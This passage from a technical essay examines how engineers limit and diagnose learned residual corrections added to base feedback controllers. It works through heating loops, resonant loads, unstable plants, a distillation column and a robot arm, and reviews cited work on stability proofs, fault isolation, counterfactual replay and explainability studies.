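x(k+1) = 0.8 x(k) + 0.5 c(k)

The error x(k) is in degrees, k counts the time steps, and c(k) is the correction as a fraction of the valve's range. The factor 0.8 already includes the base controller, which removes a fifth of the error at every step. If the clip holds c between −0.1 and 0.1, the correction can add at most 0.05 degrees per step. An error that starts at zero can therefore never exceed 0.25 degrees, whatever network computes the correction, because at that size the base controller removes 0.05 degrees per step, as much as the correction can add. If the air starts 3 degrees off target, that initial error shrinks by a fifth at each step and contributes less than 0.04 degrees after 20 steps.

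The result depends on the base controller as much as on the limit. If the base controller removed only 2% of the error per step, the same correction could build up an error of 2.5 degrees, ten times as large.

By the same arithmetic, a correction that can't push the air more than 0.25 degrees off target can't cancel a lasting offset of more than 0.25 degrees. In a linear loop like this one, tightening the limit on the correction reduces both the harm it can do and the benefit it can provide.

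### Small pushes at the wrong moments

Some stable loops amplify corrections. A flexible robot arm or a hanging load, for example, might have a damping ratio of 0.1. After a disturbance, such a loop swings back and forth, with each half-swing about 73% as large as the one before. If a constant correction of 0.1 eventually moves the output by 0.1, an engineer who tested only constant corrections would conclude that the loop passes them on unchanged.

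If the correction instead varies as a sine wave at the loop's natural frequency, the output swings by about 0.5, five times the size of the correction. The worst case is a correction that jumps between +0.1 and −0.1 at the end of each half-swing. Successive half-swings, in alternating directions, then reach 0.17, 0.30, 0.39 and 0.46, and eventually level off at 0.64, although the logged correction never exceeds 0.1. A network could cause this by accident if its corrections are meant to oppose the swing but arrive half a swing late, because they would then push in the direction of motion every time.

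Engineers can calculate the factor of 6.4 in advance, because every stable linear loop has a finite worst-case gain. They can also reduce it by filtering out corrections near the natural frequency. But they have to know about the resonance, and they can't infer it from a limit expressed as a share of the actuator's range.

Nonlinear loops can fail more badly. Sontag gives the example of a plant that obeys

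rate of change of x = x + (x² + 1)u

where u is the command. A textbook design sets u = −2x/(x² + 1), which cancels the awkward term and leaves a loop whose error simply decays. Adding a correction d changes the equation to

rate of change of x = −x + (x² + 1)d

The correction's effect now grows with the square of the error, while the pull back to zero grows only in proportion to it. With a constant d of 0.1, the error settles near 0.1 if it starts below about 9.9 and grows without bound if it starts above that. With d at 1, the error grows without bound wherever it starts. Sontag points out that even a correction that fades to zero can destabilise this loop. The base controller on its own is stable from every starting point, so testing it alone would not reveal the problem.

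Subtracting a further x from the command repairs this loop. The error then stays near 0.05 when d is 0.1 and settles near 0.57 when d is 1. Sontag proved that a similar redesign exists for a broad class of plants. If any feedback stabilises such a plant, some feedback also makes it input-to-state stable against disturbances at the actuator. Engineers can therefore often design a base controller to tolerate corrections, but they can't assume that an existing one does. The repair also requires larger commands as the error grows, and real actuators can only supply commands up to a limit.

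Input-to-state stability limits the distance from the target, whereas the third premise compares two runs of the plant, one with the correction and one without. In a linear loop, the difference between the runs obeys the same equation as the error, so the same analysis bounds both. For nonlinear plants, contraction theory compares runs directly and gives conditions under which they converge. In *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021) treat a network's learning error as an external disturbance and show that the lasting gap between the intended path and the learned one is at most proportional to that error. Applying the result requires a suitable measure of distance between states. They describe finding one for a general nonlinear plant as challenging and mostly rely on numerical optimisation.

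### Unstable plants and the order of clip and sum

Some plants move away from the target by themselves, as a pole balanced on a fingertip does. Take

x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k), with |u| at most 1

The error grows by a fifth at each step unless the controller counteracts it. At an error of 5, the growth is 1, so the strongest possible command only holds the plant where it is. The controller can recover only from errors below 5.

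Suppose the software clips the base command to the actuator's range and then adds a correction of up to 0.3. If the base command is −1 and the correction is +0.3, the plant receives −0.7. A push of 0.7 can hold back the growth only up to an error of 3.5. The correction has therefore removed 30% of the region from which the plant can recover, even though it can move the actuator by only 15% of its range in either direction.

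The adverse correction lets the error grow from 4 to 4.1, then to 4.22, and to about 5.3 after seven steps. By then, even the full command with no correction can't bring the plant back.

The result changes if the software adds the correction before clipping. Suppose the base controller outputs −1.2 times the error. At an error of 4 it outputs −4.8, the correction raises this to −4.5, and the software clips the sum to −1. The plant receives the full command, the error falls to 3.8, and the recoverable region still extends to 5.

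Swapping the order helps only when the base controller outputs a command beyond the actuator's range. The PI controller in Kretchmar's simulated heating coil limits its output to the valve's range before the network's signal is added. A predictive controller normally searches only commands the actuator can carry out, so it never outputs −4.8. With base controllers like these, engineers have to restrict the correction as the base command nears its limit, for instance by blocking any correction that would weaken a command already at full strength.

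### Fixed and relative limits

The calculations so far use a fixed limit, which allows the same maximum correction whatever the base controller is doing. *Adaptive control of a mechatronic system using constrained residual reinforcement learning* (2021) proposes scaling the limit with the base command instead. The paper proves stability for a broad class of mechatronic control loops using Lyapunov theory, which establishes stability by finding an energy-like quantity that keeps falling. It also reports experiments on a slider-crank, a mechanism that links rotation to back-and-forth motion.

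A follow-up from Ghent University, *Optimizing Cascaded Control of Mechatronic Systems through Constrained Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), gives both forms:

fixed limit: command = base + βA × network output

relative limit: command = base × (1 + βR × network output)

If the network's output lies between −1 and 1 and βR is 0.2, a base command of 50 can become anything from 40 to 60, and a base command of 5 anything from 4 to 6. The correction can never reverse the base command's direction. It continually varies the controller's overall gain by up to 20%, and control engineers have long had methods for checking whether a loop tolerates that. The drawback is that the network cannot change a base command of zero, even if zero is wrong.

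According to the Ghent paper, the relative limit gave a larger final improvement in the 2021 experiments for the same loss of performance during training. However, the paper cautions that general limits are hard to derive without knowing the application and the base controller, and its stability analysis covers only linear loops.

It also describes a conflict in tuning the base controller, which is the same trade-off between harm and benefit as in the heating loop. During training, the network's trial-and-error commands act like any other disturbance, so a base controller that suppresses disturbances well keeps the plant safe. But if it suppresses them too well, the network can't observe any effect from its actions and learns only that they make no difference.

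The Ghent group tested relative limits on a simulated drivetrain in which two motors turn one load. A speed controller chooses the total torque, a second controller divides the torque between the motors, and others set each motor's magnetic flux. The network could change the output at each level by up to 20%. Over 20 training runs, it reduced the average speed error by 14.7%, with only a small loss of performance during training. Raising the limit increased both the possible improvement and the possible loss.

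Limits at several levels can multiply. If the network raises the total torque by 20% and also raises the first motor's share by 20%, that motor's torque goes up by 44%, assuming the base controller would choose the same split at both torques. An engineer who reads "20%" in the design document might not expect a 44% increase.

### How a 20% change upset a distillation column

A relative limit can also fail to keep behaviour near the base controller's when a plant has several inputs. Kretchmar's dissertation has a clear example, although he was studying inaccurate models. He simulated a distillation column, which separates chemicals, using a model from Skogestad and Postlethwaite's control textbook. Two flows control two concentrations, and changing the flows in opposite directions affects the concentrations about 140 times as strongly as changing them together.

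One of the textbook's controllers inverts the model so that each concentration can change without disturbing the other. In the model, raising the first concentration by 1 while leaving the second unchanged takes steady flow changes of about 0.40 and 0.39. The difference between the two flow changes affects the concentrations far more than their size does.

To imitate a real column that differs from its model, Kretchmar made the first flow 20% stronger and the second 20% weaker. The same commands then acted like flows of 0.48 and 0.32, a difference about 30 times larger than commanded. When he asked for the first concentration to rise from 0 to 1, it rose to 6.5 before falling back. The second concentration, which should have stayed at 0, went above 7.

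A network with a 20% relative limit could produce the same flows on a perfectly modelled column by outputting +1 for the first flow and −1 for the second. The loop would remain stable, since both concentrations return to their targets, and each command would stay within 20% of the base command. But the column would behave very differently from how it does under the base controller alone.

Skogestad and Postlethwaite's second controller avoids this because they designed it to tolerate any 20% error in the flows. On the altered column, its squared tracking error was 0.286, compared with 0.646 for the controller that inverts the model. When the model is accurate, the second controller does worse, with an error of 0.257 compared with 0.019. The more tolerant controller is therefore the better base for a learned correction on this plant. But if the real column already differs from the model by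 20%, that difference uses up the whole allowance before the network adds anything.

The tolerant controller is also hard for engineers to read. It has eight internal states, and Kretchmar calls it "too complex to process analytically". On this column, then, choosing the base controller that best withstands a correction meets the third premise but weakens the first.

### Limits on the network's weights

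Kretchmar and his colleagues at Colorado State limited the network's weights instead of its output. Anderson, Young and colleagues base the method on the small-gain theorem in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*. The theorem applies to a loop divided into a part engineers know and a part they don't. The loop is stable if a signal always comes back smaller after one trip around it, whatever the unknown part does within its limits.

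Their analysis treats the network as the unknown part and describes it by inequalities that it must satisfy. Their networks use tanh units, which squash any input into the range from −1 to 1. The output of such a unit never changes by more than its input does. They express facts like this as integral quadratic constraints, which are inequalities on a component's input and output signals added up over all time. Another constraint limits how far and how fast the weights may move during learning. If the loop is stable for every component that satisfies these constraints, it is stable for the actual network, including while the network learns.

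Kretchmar's algorithm alternates between testing and learning. It searches for the largest changes to the current weights that still pass the stability test, and these define a box around the weights. Training then proceeds as usual until a weight reaches the edge of the box, when the algorithm pauses training and computes a new box around the new weights. The boxes alter the course of learning only if the weights approach a region where the test fails. Near that region, the boxes shrink towards zero size and learning stops.

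On the altered distillation column, adding a network to the tolerant controller reduced the squared error by 15%, from 0.286 to 0.243. Kretchmar found this gain hard to achieve because training took 500,000 simulated seconds and was sensitive to the learning settings. When he trained without the boxes, the network produced several unstable controllers during training. All of these experiments were simulated, including those on the "physical" column.

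For this task, he used a related stability test called µ-analysis instead of integral quadratic constraints. He compared the two on a simulated mass attached to a spring, where they gave similar results. The trained networks controlled the mass about equally well with either test or with neither. But without a test, one intermediate version of the network drove the mass into a sustained oscillation, so the limits on the weights mattered mainly for safety during learning.

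A later paper, *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (2021), extends the approach to networks with internal memory. During training, it repeatedly moves the network's parameters back into a set where stability conditions of the same family hold.

Weight limits allow a large correction when it is harmless, which a fixed clip can't do. But a technician can't tell from the weight limits how many percentage points the correction could move the valve, so the method supports a claim that the loop is stable but not a claim that the correction is small.

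### A limit that depends on the error

The limit could also grow with the error. In Sontag's theory, a loop is input-to-state stable exactly when it has a stability margin that is large far from the target, and the loop remains stable under any added feedback within this margin. A learned correction is an added feedback, which suggests that it can safely have more authority when the error is large.

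Kim, Kwon and colleagues worked this out for a six-jointed robot arm in *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*. In their base controller, a predictive controller plans the joint torques, and a disturbance observer compares the torque the controller applied with the torque the measured motion should have needed. The observer treats the difference as a disturbance and cancels it. To remove noise, it filters out changes faster than about 1.8 cycles per second, so it misses fast disturbances and some friction. The network supplies a torque to correct for what the observer misses.

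The proof uses the predictive controller's own cost, V, which is the score of the best plan from the arm's present state. V is zero when the arm tracks its path perfectly. The group makes three assumptions about it:

- V is small when the error is small, and large when the error is large.
- The cost of each step is at least c times the square of the error.
- A small shift in the arm's state changes V by at most γ times the size of the shift.

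With a standard condition on the end of each plan, these assumptions give an inequality for every time step:

change in V ≤ −c × error² + γ × leftover disturbance

The first term is the progress the base controller makes, and the second is the damage the disturbance does. In practice, the group measured γ per newton-metre of disturbance, so γ also covers the conversion from torque to tracking error.

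They then choose a radius r within which the error should settle. At that radius, the two terms balance if the leftover disturbance equals c × r²/γ, so they reserve this amount for disturbances that the network fails to cancel. In the worst case, the network pushes in exactly the wrong direction and its whole correction adds to the reserved amount. V still doesn't rise as long as

size of correction ≤ (c/γ) × (error² − r²)

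The limit on the correction is zero inside the radius, so the base controller works alone there. Outside it, the limit grows with the square of the error. When the network's correction exceeds the limit, the clip scales all six joint torques down by the same factor, which takes only a few multiplications.

The inequality doesn't quite prove Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the error shrinks to the radius r whatever the network does. If the network's correction is as large as the limit allows and points in the worst direction, it exactly cancels the controller's progress, so V can't rise but needn't fall. Setting the limit slightly below the calculated value would close this gap. The inequality also bounds V rather than the error itself, so the error may extend beyond r in directions where V rises slowly.

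### The price of a usable limit

The group estimated c at 9.65 and γ at 2.02 from simulation, and set r to 0.05. With these values, the formula allows a correction of about 0.04 newton-metres at an error of 0.1, which they consider typical while the arm is still settling. The disturbances that the network was supposed to cancel were on the scale of 1 newton-metre, so the provably safe correction was far too small to be useful.

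The group attributes this to stacked pessimism. The formula combines slow progress with high sensitivity, although the two rarely occur in the same state, and it assumes that the network always pushes in the worst direction, although training rewards it for doing the opposite. They therefore multiplied the limit by 3.5 and capped it at 3 newton-metres. The following figures are calculations from their constants:

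| Size of error | Provable limit | Limit in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 N·m | 0.13 N·m |
| 0.25 | 0.29 N·m | 1.0 N·m |
| 0.46 | 1.0 N·m | 3.0 N·m (the cap) |

Relaxing the limit enlarges the certified envelope, the region of error within which the proof says the system stays. The paper gives the new radius as the square root of r² + γ × cap/c but doesn't state its value. With the published constants, it comes to

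√(0.05² + 2.02 × 3.0/9.65) ≈ 0.79

The certified envelope is 0.79, about 16 times wider than the original 0.05. These numbers have no simple unit, because the error combines six joint angles in radians with six joint speeds in radians per second. If the whole error were in one joint's angle, 0.05 would be about 3 degrees and 0.79 about 45 degrees.

Even 0.79 depends on the leftover disturbance staying within the reserved amount, which is only 0.012 newton-metres. The group added the network precisely because leftover disturbances are much larger than that, and they acknowledge that larger ones widen the region in which the error settles. By their formula, a leftover disturbance of 1 newton-metre gives a radius of about 0.46 with the network switched off. If the network then adds 3 newton-metres in the worst direction, the radius doubles to about 0.92, so the formula allows the arm to stray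 twice as far as it would under the base controller alone. This comparison is the most relevant one for the third premise.

The real arm stayed much closer to its path than the proof guarantees. On a circular path, the correction reduced the average tracking error from 25.7 to 18.5 millimetres. But the evidence that the arm stays close to its path comes from these trials, which used a trained network and disturbances that the group chose. The proof covers any network output, but its guarantee is too loose to be of much practical use.

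### How far the proof applies to the real arm

Kim and colleagues describe their guarantee as conditional. Its assumptions hold only in a region away from poses in which the arm can no longer move in some direction. Calculating this region for a six-jointed arm is intractable, so they assume that it exists, as is common for predictive controllers.

The constants are another weak point. The group recorded many simulated steps and set c to the 10th percentile of the base controller's progress and γ to the 90th percentile of its sensitivity to disturbances. Progress was therefore slower than c in about a tenth of the samples, and sensitivity was higher than γ in about a tenth. These are cautious estimates of ordinary behaviour, but a proof about every state needs constants that hold in every state. The group also had to estimate them in simulation, because nobody can measure the true leftover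 disturbance on the real arm. It argues that the estimates carry over because it first adjusted the simulated arm's friction and masses to match recordings from the real one.

They also simulated a hostile network by replacing the trained one with a rule that always applied the largest permitted torque in the same direction as the disturbance. Without the limit, the error grew far beyond what the base controller alone produced. The limit suppressed this amplification and kept the error inside the theoretical envelope. The envelope is so wide that staying inside it is weak evidence, but the comparison with the unlimited network shows that the limit reduced the error. Pushing with the disturbance may not be the most harmful strategy, however, because the worst correction in the lightly damped loop above depended on the timing of the swing.

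The limit also helped during training. Without it, the network's performance collapsed partway through and took tens of training rounds to recover, which did not happen when the limit was in place. Liu and colleagues had similarly found that narrower corrections made learning easier on power grids.

Other work suggests that provable limits often interfere with the learned correction. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* reports that in an earlier design for robot arms, a safety shield based on Lyapunov theory was active up to about 70% of the time on arms with many joints. A shield that intervenes that often is a large part of the controller, so engineers who want to explain the arm's behaviour have to explain the shield too. In the paper's own design, the network adjusts the controller's parameters instead of the torques, which makes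 the set of permitted choices simpler to describe.

Some designs have no proof. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) multiplies its correction by a gate between 0 and 1, a bounded confidence value and a fixed gain. It claims no formal guarantee of safety or stability, but reports tests in which the correction did not interfere when there was no fault. The gate and the confidence value only scale the learned output, so they limit the correction only if something else limits that output. The base controller is itself a trained network, so staying near its behaviour wouldn't make the whole system much easier to understand.

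### Reasons, efficiency and other limits

A successful proof of this kind establishes that the loop is stable and that the error stays below some size. Because the proof assumes nothing about the network, it can't explain anything the network does. Kim and colleagues argue that their correction remains interpretable because it estimates a physical quantity, the torque that the observer missed. This is an advantage over a correction with no defined target. On the real arm, though, nobody can measure the missed torque, so an engineer who sees a correction of 0.8 newton-metres has no independent figure to compare it with.

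The proofs don't cover efficiency either. In the heating loop at the start of this section, suppose the correction flips between +0.1 and −0.1 at every step. The error then stays within about 0.03 degrees, much less than the 0.25 that a constant correction would cause, but the valve moves by about a fifth of its range at every step and would soon wear out. Kim and colleagues discourage such rapid switching by smoothing the network's output and penalising rapid changes during training, but their proof doesn't depend on either measure. A building could likewise hold its target temperature while its heating and cooling coils work against each other.

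A limit on the error also doesn't ensure that the plant respects its other limits. The arm's predictive controller checks torque limits when it plans, but it may still exceed them at a penalty. The network's torque is added to the command afterwards, so the plan doesn't account for it. Nor does the limit ensure that the arm avoids obstacles. If a gripper is half a metre from a joint, an error of 0.79 radians in that joint moves the gripper by nearly 40 centimetres. This certified envelope therefore can't guarantee an engineer 2 centimetres of clearance above a table, even though the arm's measured errors were about that small.

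## Telling which part caused a failure

The fourth premise is that engineers can trace a failure, such as the robot arm's gripper hitting the table, to the base controller or to the correction. This can be hard even though engineers can log the two signals separately, because both signals act on the same plant and each part responds to what the other has already done.

### Three kinds of opacity

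People who call a controller opaque may mean that they don't know how much a part can do, why it acted as it did, or how it interacts with the other parts. The 5-point clip on the heating valve helps only with the first. They still won't know why the network produced +5 rather than −5, or how the PI controller will respond to those 5 points over the next ten minutes. Clipping can also hide a clue, because network outputs of +8 and +40 both reach the valve as +5. If the log records only the clipped value, nobody will notice that the network produced an implausible +40.

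In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell instead sorted opacity by its source. Some algorithms are opaque because companies or governments keep them secret, some because many people lack the training to read them, and some produced by machine learning because of how they work and the scale at which they are useful. A PI controller may be opaque to a tenant who has never studied control, and a vendor's secret schedule may be opaque to the technician who services the boiler. Publishing the schedule would help the technician, but hardly anyone would understand a neural network better from seeing its weights.

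In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished several meanings of transparency. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. A PI controller meets this standard, but a PI controller combined with a large network does not, however tightly engineers clip the network's output, because checking a 5-point correction takes as much arithmetic as checking a 50-point one. Lipton also denied that rules and linear models are inherently transparent, since a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact network. A building with hundreds of schedules and exceptions may therefore fail the standard even without a network.

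A looser sense of interpretability requires only that each part of the model have an intuitive explanation. A residual controller partly meets this requirement, because people can explain one of its two parts. But Lipton warned that the meaning of a part can depend on the other parts of the model. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age. The meaning of a learned correction likewise depends on the base controller. If a technician retunes the base controller so that it opens the valve 5 points further, the best correction falls by 5 points, although nothing about the room has changed.

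### What two logged signals can establish

The case for traceability is still good. Suppose a room was too cold last night and the log holds the temperature error, the accumulated error, the base command, the correction and the valve position. An engineer can recompute the base command by hand from the two errors. If the recomputed and logged commands are both 50%, the PI controller did what its designers intended. If the logged command is 62% instead, something is wrong with the software or the log. The engineer can also check the network's correction. If it was +1 point, it was too small to matter by itself. An engineer couldn't make these checks on a controller that consisted only of a network.

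Physical units also help, because the correction can be compared with known values. A correction of 0.8 newton-metres that is supposed to cancel friction in a joint is plausible if similar joints have about that much friction, but suspicious if they have only a tenth of it.

Both *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* and Anderson and colleagues claim that people can understand their controllers, but their experiments measured control performance, not whether anyone could find a fault.

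The robot-arm paper also points out that conventional disturbance observers absorb errors in the arm's model into their estimate of the disturbance. An estimate in physical units can therefore mislead an engineer about the cause of a failure. If the arm picks up a tool heavier than the model assumes, the observer's estimate will show an outside torque in newton-metres, and an engineer could look in vain for something pushing the arm when the real problem is a wrong mass in the model.

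Kampmeier and colleagues remove the network after training, which avoids the question of which part failed. Engineers can then compare the new engine map with the old one, entry by entry. For a controller without a map, such as a PID loop, they propose retuning its parameters to imitate the network's contribution as closely as possible, though the controller may not be able to reproduce everything the network learned.

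### What fault isolation requires

Control engineers use the term "fault isolation" for finding which part caused a failure. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property from its acceptable condition. Detecting a fault means establishing that one is present and when, while isolating it also requires establishing its kind and location.

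The usual method is to design several tests that respond to different faults. The pattern of passed and failed tests that a fault produces is its signature, and two faults with the same signature can't be told apart. As the *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) explains, engineers can check whether a fault is detectable by considering it alone, but they have to consider all the faults together to check whether it can be isolated.

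For the heating valve, the log allows four tests. Engineers can recompute the base command, recompute the correction from a stored copy of the network and its inputs, compare the valve's position with the sum of the two, and compare the measured air temperature with the one they would expect at that valve position. If only one thing is wrong, the results are:

| What is wrong | Base command matches | Correction matches | Valve position matches | Air temperature matches |
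|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered PI software | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corrupted network weights | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stuck valve | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clogged coil | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Air sensor that reads high | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Badly chosen PI gains | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network trained to make a bad correction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The log works well for diagnosing the failures in the first three rows. A clogged coil and a faulty sensor have the same signature, but a second thermometer would distinguish them. In both cases, the base controller and the correction work as designed, so an engineer who looks for the fault only in those two parts will miss the cause.

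The cases in the last two rows are troublesome because they pass every test. A network that does exactly what it was trained to do hasn't deviated from anything, so someone can call its correction a fault only by stating what the correction should have been. Colorado State's group could do that for the network that predicted a steady valve position, but engineers usually can't do it for a network trained on rewards.

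Measurements of the plant don't help to tell whether the base controller or the learned correction caused a failure. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) treats the possible effects of each fault on the measurements as a set of directions. If one fault's directions overlap with those of the others, so that the angle between them is zero, no fixed linear combination of the measurements and their derivatives can isolate that fault at that moment. The base command and the correction act through the same valve, so five unwanted percentage points of opening warm the air equally whichever part added them, and the effects of the two parts overlap completely.

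Two faults can also cancel each other out. If a tank's outlet is partly blocked while a leak grows, a test that compares inflow, outflow and level may not detect either fault, although it would have detected each one alone. Independent faults are unlikely to cancel this way, but in a residual controller the feedback itself produces the cancellation.

### How the two signals come to cancel

*Diagnosing Feedback Control Problems*, a textbook page on instrumentation, describes the feedback loop as a circle in which "everything affects everything else". A plant with one state is enough to show the difficulty:

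x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k)

In a simple example, each command u is added to the error x. The base controller outputs −0.5x, which on its own halves the error at each step. If a faulty correction always adds +0.2, an error that starts at zero rises to 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, and settles at 0.4. There, the base command is −0.2 and the correction is +0.2, so the total command is zero and the plant stays off target. An engineer can't tell from those two logged values alone which signal is at fault.

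If the correction stopped now, the error would fall to 0.2, then 0.1, and continue toward zero. To find out whether the error would have arisen at all without the correction, the engineer has to rerun the plant from the start with the correction off. In that run, the error and the base command both stay at zero. The base controller did output the −0.2 in the log, but it wouldn't have done so on its own.

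Here both answers point to the correction. They can also disagree, as they do for the unstable plant of the previous section, where seven steps of an adverse correction let the error grow from 4 to about 5.3, too large for the full command to reduce. Suppose the correction then returns to zero. At the moment of the crash, the log shows a saturated base controller and an idle network, so an investigator who looked only at the last few seconds would blame the base controller. Removing the correction at that point changes nothing, because it is already zero. Rerunning from the start without it gives errors of 3.8, 3.56 and 3.27, and the plant recovers.

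### A correction that disappears into the integral term

A PI controller makes the problem harder to see, because it eventually cancels a steady correction added to its command. Suppose the valve must be 50% open to hold the air at 30 °C, and the network starts adding a constant, unnecessary 5 percentage points. Once the loop settles, the valve is back at 50%, with 45 points coming from the base controller and 5 from the network.

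The temperature and the valve position both look normal, and the old controller's signal is 5 points low but otherwise unchanged. A technician who sees only that signal might conclude that the boiler water has become hotter and the room needs a smaller valve opening. A technician who also sees the network's signal can tell that the network is adding 5 points, but not whether it should, because a base command of 45 with a correction of 5 holds the same temperature as a base command of 50 with no correction.

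If the technician tests the network by switching it off, the correction will look useful at first. The valve drops from 50% to 45%, and the room cools until the accumulated error has grown enough to make up the difference. The technician can see that the correction contributed nothing only after the loop settles.

The disturbance observer on a robot arm can absorb a correction in the same way. If it compares the arm's motion with only the base torque, it treats the network's torque as an outside disturbance and cancels the slowly changing part. This doesn't happen if it receives the total torque, so anyone reading the log has to know which signal the engineers connected.

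### Rerunning a failure

Engineers often test the parts of a control loop separately by opening the loop. ISA (2016), a professional society for automation engineers, describes a fired heater whose operators could not control its draft pressure and asked for the controller to be tuned. The pressure never reached its setpoint at any controller output. A consultant and an operator put the controller in manual mode so they could see how the equipment responded without the controller reacting to it. They moved the output in steps and still saw no recognisable pattern in the pressure.

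For a residual controller, an engineer could hold the total command constant to test the coil, then run the base controller alone, and then add the correction. Removing a part to see what changes is called ablation, and it works well for faults inside one part. But some failures depend on both parts. For example, a hanging load may swing wildly only when the correction arrives half a swing late in a lightly damped loop. The load then behaves acceptably if the engineer removes the correction, but it may also do so with the same correction and a better-damped base controller. The engineer would trace the failure to the correction in the first test and to the base controller in the second, and both results would be correct.

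A counterfactual replay repeats a recorded failure with one part changed. It has to include the plant, so that the sensor readings change when the commands do. For the plant that settled at 0.4, feeding the recorded readings to the base controller only reproduces the logged −0.2, because those readings already contain the effects of the correction.

That usually means a simulator, which has to be accurate where the failure happened. In *RoboPSer*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained robot hands to spin pens, where small errors in force or timing make a finger jam or the pen fall. They calibrated their simulator's actuators, delays and contacts, and trained a network to compensate for the remaining errors. This reduced joint-position error by 17.4% when the hand moved freely, but by only 0.8% when they replayed recordings in which it held a pen. Controllers trained in the calibrated simulator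 failed in all 50 real trials of every task. If engineers had used that simulator to test whether the correction caused a dropped pen, they could hardly have trusted the result.

The group later reached an average success rate of 98% with a controller that adds learned corrections to commands from a base network. On the task of spinning a pen around the thumb, it succeeded in 49 of 50 trials. The controller was deterministic, so the same readings always produced the same commands, but the starting position varied in ways too subtle to see, which changed where the fingers touched the pen and how hard. An engineer therefore could not recreate the one failed trial on the real hand to find out whether the correction caused it. Repeating the task 50 times without the correction would show how much the correction helps on average, but not whether it caused that failure.

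A simulator of a heating coil is more trustworthy than one of a spinning pen. Engineers can test a simulator by replaying the failure in it with nothing changed. If the real room got cold but the simulated one doesn't, they shouldn't use that simulator to decide what would have kept the room warm.

### Attribution methods

Once replay has shown what a correction did, attribution methods can help explain why the network produced it by scoring how much each input contributed. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) combines three of these methods for a learned controller of an industrial compressed-air system. The controller's designers changed one input at a time in chosen situations to see whether its response made sense, computed how sensitive each output was to each input, and applied SHAP, which uses a rule from game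 theory to divide a joint result among its contributors. On the heating valve, such a method might attribute 3 of the 5 points to the outdoor temperature and 2 to the time of day.

These scores can expose a network that relies on an irrelevant sensor, but they are less reliable for explaining why it produced a particular output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that a separate explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful to it, because a completely faithful explanation could replace it. An explanation may even reproduce a model's outputs while using different inputs. She also pointed out that when something goes wrong, engineers "must troubleshoot two models rather than one". With a residual controller, they would have to check the base controller, the network and the explanation. Rudin advises using interpretable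 models from the start. In control, that would favour a short table or formula for the correction wherever one performs nearly as well as a network.

A failure that develops over many steps can also have a sensible explanation at every step. When the correction arrives half a swing late, an attribution method would rightly name the load's measured speed as the main reason for each push, which is what an engineer would hope to see. The mistake is the delay between measuring and pushing, which can't be seen in any single step. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) likewise treats explaining individual actions as only part of what plant operators need before they accept a learned controller.

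Engineers can also use SHAP to score whole parts of a controller, but when parts interact, the scores depend partly on a convention for dividing their joint effect. In the simulated Ghent drivetrain, two 20% increases can combine to raise one motor's torque by 44%. Each alone would add 20 percentage points, and the other 4 come from combining them. SHAP averages what a change adds when it comes first (20 points) and when it comes last (24), so each change scores 22. The scores add up to the full 44, but they don't show that if the motor overheats only above 140% of its original torque, neither change would cause overheating alone.

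### Can people find the faulty part?

No published experiment appears to have asked operators to find a deliberately planted fault in a residual controller. The closest evidence comes from games, simulated driving and control rooms. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which people looked for deliberate flaws in learned agents. In one, by Olson and colleagues, an agent played Space Invaders with its own ship removed from its input. Non-experts identified the flaw 57% of the time at first, and 90% of the time after they saw game scenes altered in ways that would have changed the agent's action. So explanations can help people find a fault, at least when a single network chooses the actions and the fault is a missing input.

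A more relevant experiment used a controller made of two parts. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), Amitai, Amir and Avni built a simulated car that drove normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen. A second policy then took over and tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning had to work out what triggered the change. Eight could search for clips by describing how a clip should start and end. The other five watched a fixed selection of important moments.

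One of the students with the search tool watched two clips of the fault and hypothesized that it was triggered by being above another car, either in any lane or only in the second lane. The student then searched for clips that would refute each hypothesis, rejected a third possibility, and settled on the right answer. The session took about 40 minutes. According to Rachum and colleagues, the students who watched the fixed selection made more correct guesses at first, and the search tool was better only after people had used it to check their guesses repeatedly.

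These students had an easier task than someone diagnosing a residual controller. Only one policy drove the car at a time, whereas a base controller and a correction act together at every step. The students also knew what the fault looked like before they searched for its trigger, and nothing was going wrong while they searched.

Tests also need to measure whether people can identify the cause of a failure. In the control-room experiment in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), participants rated how explainable, trustworthy and helpful the AI's suggestions were. High ratings show that people feel they understand, but not necessarily that they can find a fault. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 people that treated accuracy in recognising the cause of a failure separately from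 satisfaction and trust.

Rachum and colleagues propose to go further and score an explanation by how well somebody can repair the agent with it. An AI coding agent will do the repairs in their planned tests, one of which uses a data-centre cooling controller whose temperature sensor reads 5 °C too high. They predict that some explanations will make repairs worse by pointing to a real symptom that didn't cause the fault. The base command that reads 5 points low would be such a symptom. An experiment with diagnostic aids gives the prediction some support. Operators who relied on automation made many more errors when it misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one.

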